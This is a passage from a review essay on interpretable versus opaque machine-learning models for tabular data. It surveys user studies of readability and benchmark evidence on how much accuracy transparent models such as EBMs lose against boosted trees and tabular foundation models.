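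Counts of rules or conditions are a less reliable guide to readability when models are similar in size. A few long rules can be harder to understand than many short ones, even when the total number of conditions is the same. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three programs that add up the effects of many rules, and finds that the sum is often unreadable although each rule is readable. Several rules may apply to the same case and push the score in opposite directions, or test the same feature at different thresholds so that their effects accumulate. A prediction is therefore harder to trace when more rules apply at once. A set of 30 rules in which two apply to each applicant could be easier to use than a set of 12 that all apply.

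*SR4-Fit* (2026) proposes a more elaborate measure, the Rule Understandability Score, which combines the stability, compactness and complexity of a set of rules. All three are properties of the rules, so the score does not measure whether anyone understands them.

In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) give an example of a formula that is fully visible but still very hard to read. Their loan-default model multiplies 42 features, each raised to its own power, such as 1.19 for total interest received and −0.85 for the last payment. They then simplify such formulas in stages. In one example, three features remain, with powers of 1.4 for credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), −0.9 for months employed and −0.4 for age. A scorecard converts these into 5 points for high utilisation, 3 for a short time in work and 1 for being young, and flags anyone with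 at least 6 points. A tally counts the conditions and flags anyone who meets two.

All three versions use three features, so by feature count they are equally readable, although the tally is clearly the simplest. They also make different decisions. The tally flags a young applicant with low utilisation and a short time in work, while the scorecard gives the same person only 4 points and does not flag them. On four financial datasets, dropping the weakest features barely reduced performance, and the simpler rules could still classify well even when they no longer ranked people as the original formula did. Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simplified versions easier to read, but their preferred version depended on their profession. This is direct evidence that readability depends on the reader, but it covers only how easy the models seemed, and people can misread a model that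 seems easy.

Some researchers limit their models to about seven elements, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article on the "magical number seven". Miller was writing about how many items people can hold in short-term memory, but a loan officer with a printed decision tree doesn't need to memorise it. It is also unclear what counts as one item, since an experienced officer may think of "high income and low debt" as a single type of borrower.

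### Reading and remembering rules

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) show why it matters whether people are reading an explanation or remembering it. They trained small neural networks to judge the quality of wines and whether mushrooms were edible, using six features for each. To explain the networks, they showed one group a surrogate tree with two or three levels, another group a surrogate linear model with three or six non-zero weights, and a third group a mixture of both. The 340 participants, recruited online, spent 40 trials predicting the network's answer and another 40 trying to reverse it by changing one feature. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

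When people could see the tree, they predicted the network's answer correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. When it was hidden, both figures fell to 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. A memory limit may therefore matter for a nurse who has to apply a rule from memory, but much less for an auditor who has the model on a screen.

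Neither trees nor weights were better overall. For mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, people did better with a visible tree than with visible weights (78.7% against 65.6%). For wine, with the explanations hidden, they did better if they had learned the weights rather than the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). The size of the explanation had no significant effect, which is some evidence against measuring readability by counting leaves, though the range of sizes was narrow. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results describe readers who could already understand such explanations.

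People were much worse at reversing the network's answer. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. These trees were surrogates that agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, but their thresholds were often in different places from the network's boundary. When a tree makes the decisions itself, crossing into a leaf with the other answer always works. The result is therefore evidence against surrogates at least as much as against the claim that trees show people what to change.

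Decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, may be easier to understand than rules or trees. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave inexperienced users the same kinds of problems with all three. The users were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables. A tree and a table can represent the same decision boundary, so a model's readability depends partly on its layout.

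*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) provides the evidence that the type of model also matters. Users had to work out a model's prediction and then say how it would change if the input changed slightly. They could do this for decision trees and logistic regression, and did best with trees, but consistently failed with the largest neural networks. The results suggest a limit of around 100 arithmetic operations. But the study included no trees or regressions that large, because they might not have fitted on the screen, so it is unclear whether users failed because of the models' type or their size.

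### Predicting apartment prices

Being able to work out a model's prediction is useful only if it leads to something else, such as better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear regression. The smaller version used two features:

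$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The larger version of the model used eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

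In the first experiment, 252 people estimated apartment prices without a model. The other 998 guessed what a model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of a two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. Following it more closely would have helped, since people's own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

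The researchers also included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 is for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not, even though seeing the weights might have helped them notice the problem. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, the evidence was mixed.

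The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. When 1,000 new participants estimated every price before seeing the model, those who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistakes. In the last experiment, with 800 people, those who saw the weights were again worse, but the difference essentially disappeared for participants who got a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A bank could similarly ask staff for their own judgment first or flag unusual applications. The lack of any benefit on ordinary cases is harder to fix. It appeared in all three experiments that tested for it, and the third also found no benefit on a second measure, how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's.

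The size of the model also mattered. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. Still, a linear model with eight weights is tiny by the usual standards, and it was already too much for people to work through in a few minutes.

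### Student grades and house prices

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both accuracy and understanding on two public policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to inspect. The researchers assumed there were resources for only a quarter of the students or houses, so besides accuracy they measured precision among the 25% with the highest scores, which is the share of that group that were true positives.

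| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The best opaque and transparent models differ by only 0.01 in accuracy. For houses, though, boosted trees lead by 0.07 in precision where the assessors would use the predictions. The student data make the task too easy for both kinds of model, because the counts of absences and failures include the year the models are predicting.

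Bell and colleagues then surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each saw one opaque model and one transparent model, in random order. The opaque model was a random forest, with or without SHAP explanations, and the transparent one was a linear regression or a decision tree. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house, named its most important feature overall, and rated how well they understood it and how confusing it was.

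On average, people did about equally well on both tasks with opaque and transparent models. Their results differed far more between the two transparent models, the decision tree and linear regression. Only 20 of the 76 people who saw the housing tree picked the most important feature, the official grade of the house. Many chose the feature at the top of the tree or one near the bottom, although the instructions listed each feature's importance. With linear regression, 71 of 84 people picked the right feature, and with the random forest and SHAP, 75 of 88 did.

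In both of Bell and colleagues' surveys, people found the transparent models significantly more confusing, yet the paper concludes that the two kinds of model did not differ in explainability on any measure. The equal scores on the tasks are also weaker evidence than they appear, because each person answered only one question of each type per model. With about 160 pairs of answers each, the surveys could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points.

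The prediction task also may not have measured how well people understood the model. Everyone who saw the random forest also saw a ranking of its features. A teacher who knows that first-year grades matter most can guess that a student with poor grades will probably fail, without knowing how the forest combines its trees. Bell and colleagues accept this, and compare it to using a television without knowing how it produces a picture. Knowing the ranking may be enough for a teacher deciding whom to tutor, but it would not be enough for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats an unusual student.

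They also suggest that an opaque model may be both the most accurate and the easiest to explain. But no participant saw the boosted trees, the one model that was clearly more accurate and the source of the 0.07 lead, so the surveys didn't measure how well people would understand it. Participants saw the random forest instead, which had the same precision in the top quarter as the decision tree for houses and the linear regression for students.

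### Replies from defenders of transparent models

Defenders of transparent models can reply that these experiments tested the wrong people. Most participants were members of the public recruited online. The participants in Bell's surveys worked in relevant fields, but they spent only nine or ten minutes on the questions, and their answers affected no real students or taxpayers. A credit analyst who uses the same scorecard for years has time to learn what each line means.

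The participants also could not change the model, only predict its output or adjust its estimates one case at a time. Rudin's argument is mostly about experts who fix the model or its data, as the engineers did in the manhole project. When a doctor corrects the asthma term in a pneumonia model, the correction applies to every later patient with asthma, even if the staff who use the model never look at its curves.

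In the apartment experiments, the weights that distracted participants also let Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues check their model in this way. They saw that it added $350,000 per bathroom, knew that extra bathrooms would make its predictions wrong, and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. They also note that a transparent model may be easier to apply by hand and that it lets officials check for forbidden factors such as race.

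These replies narrow the claim for transparent models. If the benefit comes from experts who check a model before anyone uses it, a bank has less reason to show its formula to every loan officer and might do better to hide the weights until someone asks for them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. The evidence for expert checking is also weaker than the evidence against casual use, because it consists mostly of case histories without a comparison group, such as the manhole project.

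### Experiments that would separate the views

The most useful experiment would give experts a realistic job and enough time to do it. A bank could take an old dataset and plant ten known errors in it, such as missing incomes replaced by the average, or a column that reveals the outcome. It could then randomly assign its credit analysts to an additive model, to boosted trees with SHAP and counterfactual explanations, or to boosted trees with test results alone. After two weeks, the bank would count the errors and false alarms each group had reported, and measure how accurate the repaired models were on clean data. If Rudin is right, the analysts with the additive model should find more errors. If they find no more than the group with explanations, the case for the opaque model becomes much stronger.

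Testing Lipton's position requires models of different types but equal size. An experimenter could build trees, linear models and networks that each need 20, 50, 100 or 200 operations per prediction, and test novices and trained analysts on all of them. If only size matters, scores should fall at about the same rate for every type as size grows. If people can still follow a tree of 100 operations but not a network of 20, the type of model matters as well. New studies aren't always this carefully designed. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares a new kind of additive model with the standard kind that has pair terms, but its study had only 25 participants, who saw the standard model on a single dataset. They all answered questions about the new model first, so any difference between the two models' scores could come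 from practice or fatigue.

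## How much accuracy transparent models lose on tabular data

The accuracy gap is the difference in predictive performance between the best opaque model and the best transparent model on the same data. It varies widely between individual datasets. The gap was nine percentage points on Breiman's printed-letter data, about one point on the student and housing data in Bell and colleagues' study, and zero on the FICO credit data. Benchmarks covering dozens or hundreds of datasets also seem to disagree, mainly because they include different transparent and opaque models.

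### Transparent models with at most seven elements

A 2022 study in the *Journal of Big Data* compared transparent and opaque models on 90 datasets. Transparent models could have at most seven elements, meaning leaves in a decision tree, rules in a rule list or coefficients in a logistic regression. The opaque models were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines with curved boundaries that keep as far as possible from the nearest cases of each class. Trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements also counted as opaque.

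The researchers used all the two-class problems in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of real and simulated datasets. They trained each model on three quarters of a dataset and tested it on the rest. They tuned settings, such as a tree's maximum depth, by five-fold cross-validation. For each combination of settings, they trained the model on four fifths of the training data, checked it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for checking.

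On 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%), the best opaque model had a higher F1 than the best transparent one. On the other 28, the transparent model did at least as well. Most of the gaps were close to zero, a few were very large, and on a few datasets the transparent models were clearly better. An average would hide this pattern. If 80 datasets had a gap of half a percentage point and ten had a gap of 20 points, the average would be about 2.7 points, even though no dataset had a gap of that size.

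The researchers also trained small surrogates on the predictions of the best opaque model instead of the true labels. These surrogates make the decisions themselves, so they are judged on accuracy rather than fidelity to the opaque model. On average they scored slightly higher than small models trained on the true labels. The improvement was clear on the datasets where an opaque model had beaten the transparent ones, and there was no significant difference on the others. One possible reason is that the opaque model filters out random errors in the labels, so the small model learns from cleaner examples. Part of the improvement may also come from the selection process, since each surrogate was the best of five kinds of model and each ordinary transparent model was the best of only three.

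This matters because the researchers picked the best models by their scores on the test data, which inflates the winners' scores. Suppose several models have a true accuracy of 80% and the test set has 250 cases. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of three would score about 82.1% on average, and the best of six about 83.2%. Each dataset had three kinds of transparent model and up to six opaque ones, so picking winners this way could make the opaque models look about a point better even if all the models were equally accurate. The actual bias is probably smaller, because models tested on the same cases tend to make the same errors.

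The choice of models also affects the measured accuracy gap, in both directions. The study left out gradient boosting, which was then the usual first choice for tabular data, and this probably made the gap too small. It also left out additive models, and a logistic regression with seven coefficients is a weak alternative on a dataset with forty useful features. A bank willing to read the forty curves of an additive model would lose less accuracy than these results imply.

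### Additive models with no size limit

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models on 20 datasets. They used cross-validation and an extensive hyperparameter search, for a total of 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

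Only five of the seven other models in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) were opaque: random forests, two boosted-tree programs (XGBoost and CatBoost), an ordinary neural network, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The remaining two were decision trees and linear or logistic regression. Ten of the datasets were for classification and ten for regression.

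An additive model in this study could have a curve for every feature. Kruschel and colleagues assessed readability separately, using six properties, including sparsity, smoothness and how easily a person can plot the model. Billa and colleagues object that these criteria gave odd results, such as a low interpretability rank for decision trees.

The conclusion is also modest, since it rejects only the idea that a model must be opaque to be highly accurate. A few datasets where an additive model is about as accurate as an opaque one are enough to refute that idea, even if additive models are slightly less accurate on average. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, for example, reports that additive models scored 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower than opaque models on the area under the curve when predicting deaths and lengths of stay from hospital records.

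Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a new additive model, CoGA²M, on a much larger scale. It builds each curve from splines at three levels of detail, with 4, 16 and 64 joints, and adds a term for every pair of features. They ran it on the 300 datasets of TALENT, a benchmark that includes results for about 30 other models. Without any tuning, CoGA²M ranked seventh of 32 on both two-class and multi-class problems, and 11th of 29 on regression. Like most of the leading models, it was typically only slightly more accurate than an ordinary neural network.

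CoGA²M is much harder to read than the pneumonia model, which had ten pair terms. With 30 features, it has 435 possible pair terms, each shown as a heat map. Training penalises large terms, which may shrink many of them, but Dimitriadis and colleagues do not report how many a reader would have to inspect. They found that versions with only one-feature curves predicted less well. So even if the best additive models nearly match opaque ones, an additive model with only thirty curves to read can be less accurate than one with hundreds of heat maps.

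### TabArena

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tried to measure each model at its best. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, simulated data, datasets with fewer than 500 training cases, and tables made from images or text. They also removed data where a random split would be misleading, such as when the model must predict the future from the past.

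The comparison covered 16 kinds of model, including the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), linear models (logistic regression for predicting classes and linear regression for predicting numbers), boosted trees, neural networks and tabular foundation models. Most were tried in one default configuration and 200 random ones, each trained for up to an hour on each split of the data. The EBM's training did not stop at the one-hour limit, which helped it slightly but affected fewer than 1% of its configurations.

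The leaderboard ranks the models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every two models, and the one with the lower error wins. If models A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the expected probability that A wins is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means ten wins for every loss. Erickson and colleagues set the rating of a random forest with default settings to 1000. The last column below applies the formula to their ratings:

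| Model | Elo | Improvability | Expected wins against the tuned EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned and ensembled | 1569 | 6.4% | 87% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1475 | 7.8% | 80% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1292 | 14.4% | 58% |
| EBM, tuned | 1236 | 15.0% | – |
| Random forest, tuned | 1150 | 15.9% | 38% |
| Linear model, tuned | 882 | 31.4% | 12% |

"Ensembled" means that the final prediction is a weighted average over several of the configurations. RealMLP led the table only when ensembled, so tuned CatBoost is a fairer comparison for the EBM, which was tuned but not ensembled. The EBM loses to CatBoost on about four datasets in five. But it beats the tuned random forest more often than not, and the linear model far more often. Breiman had given random forests an A+ for prediction in 2001.

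### From ranks to errors

Elo ratings are based only on wins and losses, so they don't measure how much better one model performs than another. If one model had an AUC of 0.851 on every dataset and another had 0.850, the first would win every match and end up with a much higher rating, even though the difference would be too small to matter to most banks.

Improvability does take size into account. For one dataset, it is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the error of the model in question:

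$$\text{improvability} = \frac{\text{error} - \text{lowest error}}{\text{error}} \times 100\%$$

Erickson and colleagues average improvability over the datasets. For problems with two classes, the error is one minus the AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.80 and the best model has 0.83, their errors are 0.20 and 0.17. The best model's error is 15% lower, so the EBM's improvability is 15%. RealMLP's average is 6.4% because no model is the best on every dataset. An EBM had the lowest error on two of the 51 datasets.

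On average, the lowest error is 85% of the tuned EBM's error and 93.6% of RealMLP's. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that RealMLP's error is typically about 9% lower than the EBM's. This is approximate, because the ratio of two averages differs from the average of the ratios. On a dataset where the EBM has an AUC of 0.80, RealMLP would have about 0.82. Given 1,000 random pairs of a borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the EBM would put 200 in the wrong order and RealMLP about 180. By the same calculation, RealMLP's error is about 27% lower than the tuned linear model's.

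Improvability can also mislead when errors are tiny. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report on a tabular foundation model, cites two TabArena datasets, one on contaminants in hazelnut spread and one on bankruptcies of Polish companies, where leading models have an AUC above 0.997. If the best model has an AUC of 0.999, a model with 0.998 has an improvability of 50%, although it misranks only one more pair in a thousand. A few such datasets can noticeably raise a model's average improvability.

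### Whether an ensemble of EBMs is still readable

Even TabArena's "tuned" EBM is an average, because by default the benchmark splits the training data into eight parts, trains eight copies of a model that each leave out one part, and averages their predictions. The ensembled version also averages over different configurations. Averaging trees turns them into a forest, which raises the question of whether an average of EBMs is still transparent.

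If the program averages the scores, the answer is yes. Write $f_j^{(k)}$ for the curve of feature $j$ in copy $k$. Leaving out the pair terms, the average of $K$ copies is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\beta^{(k)} + \sum_j f_j^{(k)}(x_j)\Big) = \bar\beta + \sum_j \bar f_j(x_j)$$

where $\bar f_j$ is the average of the $K$ curves for feature $j$. The result is an additive model with one curve per feature, as before. The EBM's own training already averages curves from many resamples in this way.

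Pair terms can be averaged in the same way, but each copy may contain different pairs. If eight copies have ten heat maps each, the averaged model could have as many as 80, though copies trained on mostly the same data will probably share many pairs.

Classification adds a complication if the program averages probabilities instead of log-odds. Suppose two copies give an applicant log-odds of 0 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. The average probability is 0.74, but a model with the averaged curves gives log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88. No single set of curves exactly reproduces the averaged probabilities. Copies trained on similar data usually agree much more closely, so merging their curves should change the predictions very little, but the bank would have to test the merged model to be sure. The bank could also do without the ensemble of configurations, since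 ensembling lowers the EBM's improvability by only 0.6 points.

Averaging under this protocol makes other transparent models harder to interpret. Eight averaged trees do not generally reduce to one small tree, and averaging eight point scores produces fractional points. TabArena includes no single trees, rule lists or point scores, so a hospital cannot use its results to estimate how much accuracy it would lose with a score that doctors can add up by hand.

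TabArena also sets no limit on the size of an EBM. Three of its datasets have more than 1,000 features, and an EBM that uses them all has more than 1,000 curves. Each curve is still readable, but Lipton would not call the whole model transparent, and an expert is unlikely to check every curve for something like the asthma effect. The EBM's ratings therefore measure how much accuracy a model loses by being additive, and a model that someone can read in full may lose more.

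### The opaque frontier in 2026

Boosted trees and tuned neural networks are no longer the most accurate models on TabArena. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, reports Elo scores of 1631 for TabPFN-3 and 1866 for TabPFN-3.5, both without tuning. TabPFN-3.5 came out in September 2026 and has 220 million parameters. A version of it that does more computation for each table reaches 1910. The top ten now contains no EBMs, only tabular foundation models and automated systems that combine many models.

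These ratings are not comparable with those of 2025, because Elo depends on the field of opponents. The datasets are still the same 51, but the older models' scores have changed:

| Model | Elo, 2025 | Elo, September 2026 | Improvability, 2025 | Improvability, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | – | 1866 | – | 7.0% |
| TabPFN-3 | – | 1631 | – | 11.0% |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1569 | 1474 | 6.4% | 14.3% |
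| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | 1532 | 1404 | 8.3% | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1475 | 1382 | 7.8% | 16.3% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1409 | 1329 | 9.4% | 17.4% |

Tuned CatBoost's improvability has doubled because the lowest error on a typical dataset has fallen, not because CatBoost has become worse. The lowest error was 92.2% of CatBoost's in 2025 and 83.7% by September 2026, a drop of about 9%. The figures for the other three older models in the table give nearly the same drop.

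Prior Labs' tables leave out the EBM, but the same drop gives an estimate of its improvability. If the lowest error was 85% of the tuned EBM's in 2025 and has since fallen by 9%, the EBM's improvability is now about 23%. TabPFN-3.5's error would be about 17% lower than the EBM's, compared with 9% for the leader of 2025. On a dataset where the EBM has an AUC of 0.80, the best single model of 2025 would have had about 0.82, and TabPFN-3.5 would have about 0.83. On this estimate, the accuracy gap for additive models has nearly doubled, though it is still small for many purposes. The nearly solved datasets make the gap look somewhat larger than it is.

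This counts against Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks cannot make noticeable progress on noisy problems. By the Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 should beat tuned CatBoost on about 94% of datasets, and CatBoost usually beats the EBM. But the claim was only about noisy data, and an overall rating does not separate noisy datasets from clean ones.

### Accuracy among transparent models

Billa and colleagues compared several kinds of transparent model on 216 real datasets from the Penn collection, 137 for regression and 79 for two-class classification. They tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification, with four used for both. Each method got up to 50 rounds of tuning and 100 minutes per setting on a single processor core, then five minutes to train the final model. They also restricted the settings to keep the models readable, for example by limiting ordinary decision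 trees to a depth of six.

In regression, the EBM ranked first by a significant margin. Three methods came next: symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data; IGANN, an additive model that starts with straight lines and uses small neural networks to bend them where a straight line fits poorly; and a linear regression on squares and products of the features, with a penalty that removes most of these terms. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour predictions came last. When Billa and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, the difference between the EBM and symbolic regression was not significant, so someone who prefers a formula to the EBM's curves might lose little accuracy.

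In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, was clearly the worst. The other five methods, including logistic regression and two kinds of tree, were hard to tell apart. The measured properties of a dataset did not help predict which method would do best on it, so a bank would have to train several and compare them.

Such rankings can depend on how the models are tuned. In an earlier study, IGANN's developers found that it could outperform the EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's settings, which did not let the EBM use pair terms.

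The sparser models took longer to train. GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree, took about 100 times as long as the usual greedy algorithm. Its trees had significantly fewer nodes and were only slightly less accurate. IGANN was the slowest method in both tasks. Billa and colleagues call this extra time an "interpretability tax". It is easily manageable for a bank that retrains its model once a year but may not be for a company that retrains every hour.

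Billa and colleagues conclude that modern interpretable methods can achieve competitive accuracy, but their study compares these methods only with each other. Without opaque models, it cannot measure the accuracy gap. The best of the interpretable methods could match boosted trees on all 216 datasets or be much less accurate on most of them.

### When new cases differ from the training data

Most benchmarks split the data at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. A bank's future applicants may not resemble its past ones, so a model that is slightly less accurate on a random split could still be the better choice if it loses less accuracy when the applicants change.

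Billa and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of outcomes. For classification, they varied the share of positive cases in the test data between half and twice the share in the full dataset. For regression, they held out a quarter of the range of outcomes, for example by training on the cheaper three quarters of houses and testing on the most expensive quarter. The order of the methods stayed largely the same. In regression, the EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while decision trees and the regression on squares and products did worse relative to the other methods. Linear regression with a penalty on its weights held up relatively well.

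Dimitriadis and colleagues did include an opaque model, LightGBM, in a different test. They removed a connected region from the middle of each dataset, trained on everything outside it, and tested on the cases inside. To find the regions that were hardest to predict, they used an automatic search guided by a third model. They measured performance by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse.

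On 18 of 22 regression datasets, CoGA²M's $R^2$ fell by less than LightGBM's. The average difference was 0.25, but two datasets, on laptop prices and on treasury data, account for more than half of the total, and the median was about 0.12. This is some evidence that additive structure helps where data are missing, although a model whose $R^2$ falls less may still predict worse if it started lower.

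The benefit may not extend to EBMs. CoGA²M's smooth curves can continue a trend across a gap in the data, whereas LightGBM's trees predict a constant within each leaf and so tend to repeat the values from the edge of the gap. An EBM also builds its curves from trees, so it has the same limitation, at least along each feature. Dimitriadis and colleagues did not test an EBM, so CoGA²M's advantage could come as much from the smoothness of its curves as from adding them up.

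Opaque models are also improving on changing data. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes predictions for later dates and for groups absent from the training data. Tuned neural networks still do better on the datasets with later dates, new groups or very large tables, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best tuned models on later dates and new groups when the tables have at most 100,000 rows.

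### Why the benchmarks seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of opaque models. On TabArena, the tuned EBM ranks above the tuned random forest and below every tuned boosted-tree program. The same EBM on the same data would appear to lose no accuracy if the strongest opaque model in the benchmark were a random forest, some if it were CatBoost, and more if it were TabPFN-3.5.

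The definition of a transparent model matters at least as much. The tuned EBM is 354 Elo points above the tuned linear model, more than the 333 points between the EBM and RealMLP. The gap is therefore much smaller if curves and heat maps count as readable than if only weighted sums do. The 90-dataset study used an even stricter definition, which limited a regression to seven weights.

These two choices can offset each other. The opaque models in the 90-dataset study won 69% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 140 Elo points. Tuned CatBoost leads the tuned EBM on TabArena by 239 points, even though an EBM can be far more complex than a seven-leaf tree. The small models probably did comparatively well because their opponents were weaker, but the choice of datasets must have had some effect too. The Penn collection includes simulated data and many small tables. Testing on a quarter of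 a 200-case dataset means using only 50 cases, so one extra error changes the accuracy by two percentage points and chance may determine which model wins.

Researchers also describe similar results differently. On the 90 datasets, the opaque model is usually more accurate, but the difference is usually small. The first finding is easier to see in a leaderboard, and the second in a table of average scores. Half a percentage point may matter to a hospital that screens 100,000 people a year. For a bank with 500 applicants a year, it would mean two or three more errors, which is less than the variation the bank might expect from chance.

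### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compares the strongest current transparent and opaque models under the same conditions. Such a comparison would include TabPFN-3.5 and tuned boosted trees as the opaque models, and EBMs, optimal sparse trees and point scores as the transparent ones. Researchers would choose the settings on validation data and use the test data only once, after choosing the model. They would also need to set generous time limits. RiskSLIM can need hours to find the best point score, so a one-hour limit could make point scores look less accurate than they are.

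One study capped models at seven elements and another set no cap, so they leave out the models that most organisations would consider, such as a tree with 15 leaves or an EBM with 12 curves and three heat maps. A more useful study would vary the size and report the best accuracy at each one, so that a bank could see how much accuracy an eighth or a twentieth element adds. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas developed a method that could produce most of this. It tunes for accuracy and readability together and returns a range of models. It measures readability by how many features a model uses, how many of them interact, and how many have effects that both rise and fall. These measures still count parts of the model, and the experiments with readers found that such counts do not always predict what people understand.

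When the researchers average several EBMs, they should merge the curves and test the merged model, since that is the model a person would read. They should also report the accuracy gap on each dataset in units a user can interpret, such as extra errors per 1,000 applicants at the threshold a bank would use, with a margin of error from repeated splits. They could include Elo ratings and average ranks as well.

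The work people do on the data is the hardest part to include in a comparison. TabArena tests models on each dataset as it stands, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better features could change the ranking. Tests on fixed datasets also miss gains like those in Rudin's manhole project. Measuring such gains would require two teams with the same budget and the same raw records, one using transparent models and the other using opaque models with post-hoc explanations. Both teams could clean the data and build new features before a final test on fresh cases. Doing this for a few dozen datasets would be very expensive, but even five or six would provide evidence about these gains that fixed benchmarks cannot.

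## What makes the loss of accuracy large or small

The accuracy gap varies so much between datasets because a model's errors have three sources, and limiting the choice to readable models affects each one differently. Irreducible noise in the outcomes causes errors that no model can avoid. Approximation error is the extra error of the best model in the chosen class, such as the best possible seven-leaf tree, compared with the best rule of any kind. Estimation error comes from limited data, which usually lead training to a worse model than the best in the class. If $R^*$ is the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve, $h_0$ the best model in the class and $\hat h$ the model that training returns, then

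$$R(\hat h) = R^* + [R(h_0) - R^*] + [R(\hat h) - R(h_0)]$$

The three terms in a model's error are the noise, the approximation error and the estimation error. Restricting the class of models cannot lower the approximation error, because every model in the smaller class also belongs to the larger one. But it usually lowers the estimation error, because fewer bad models can fit the training data by chance.

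### How a restriction can lose, tie or win

Suppose noise causes 20 percentage points of error in a bank's loan decisions. A flexible class of models has no approximation error, and a readable class has 2 points of it. With 400 past borrowers, the estimation error is 8 points for the flexible class and 2 for the readable one, and both estimation errors halve each time the number of borrowers quadruples.

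| Past borrowers | Error of flexible model | Error of readable model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| 3,600 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 40,000 | 20.8% | 22.2% |

The readable model is more accurate on the small dataset, equally accurate on the medium one and less accurate on the large one. With still more data, the gap approaches 2 points, the difference in approximation error.

Noise also affects how much a wrong boundary costs. In the earlier example, a tree that disagreed with a network about 10% of applicants lost only one point of accuracy, because the network was right about just 55% of them. If the network is right about a share $q$ of them, the tree's extra error is

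$$10\% \times (2q - 1)$$

The loss of accuracy is 4 points if $q$ is 0.7 and 10 points if the network is always right. Noise therefore reduces the accuracy lost by using a crude boundary. It also tends to raise the estimation error of flexible models, as the theorems about Rashomon sets assume.

### Readability as a constraint on learning

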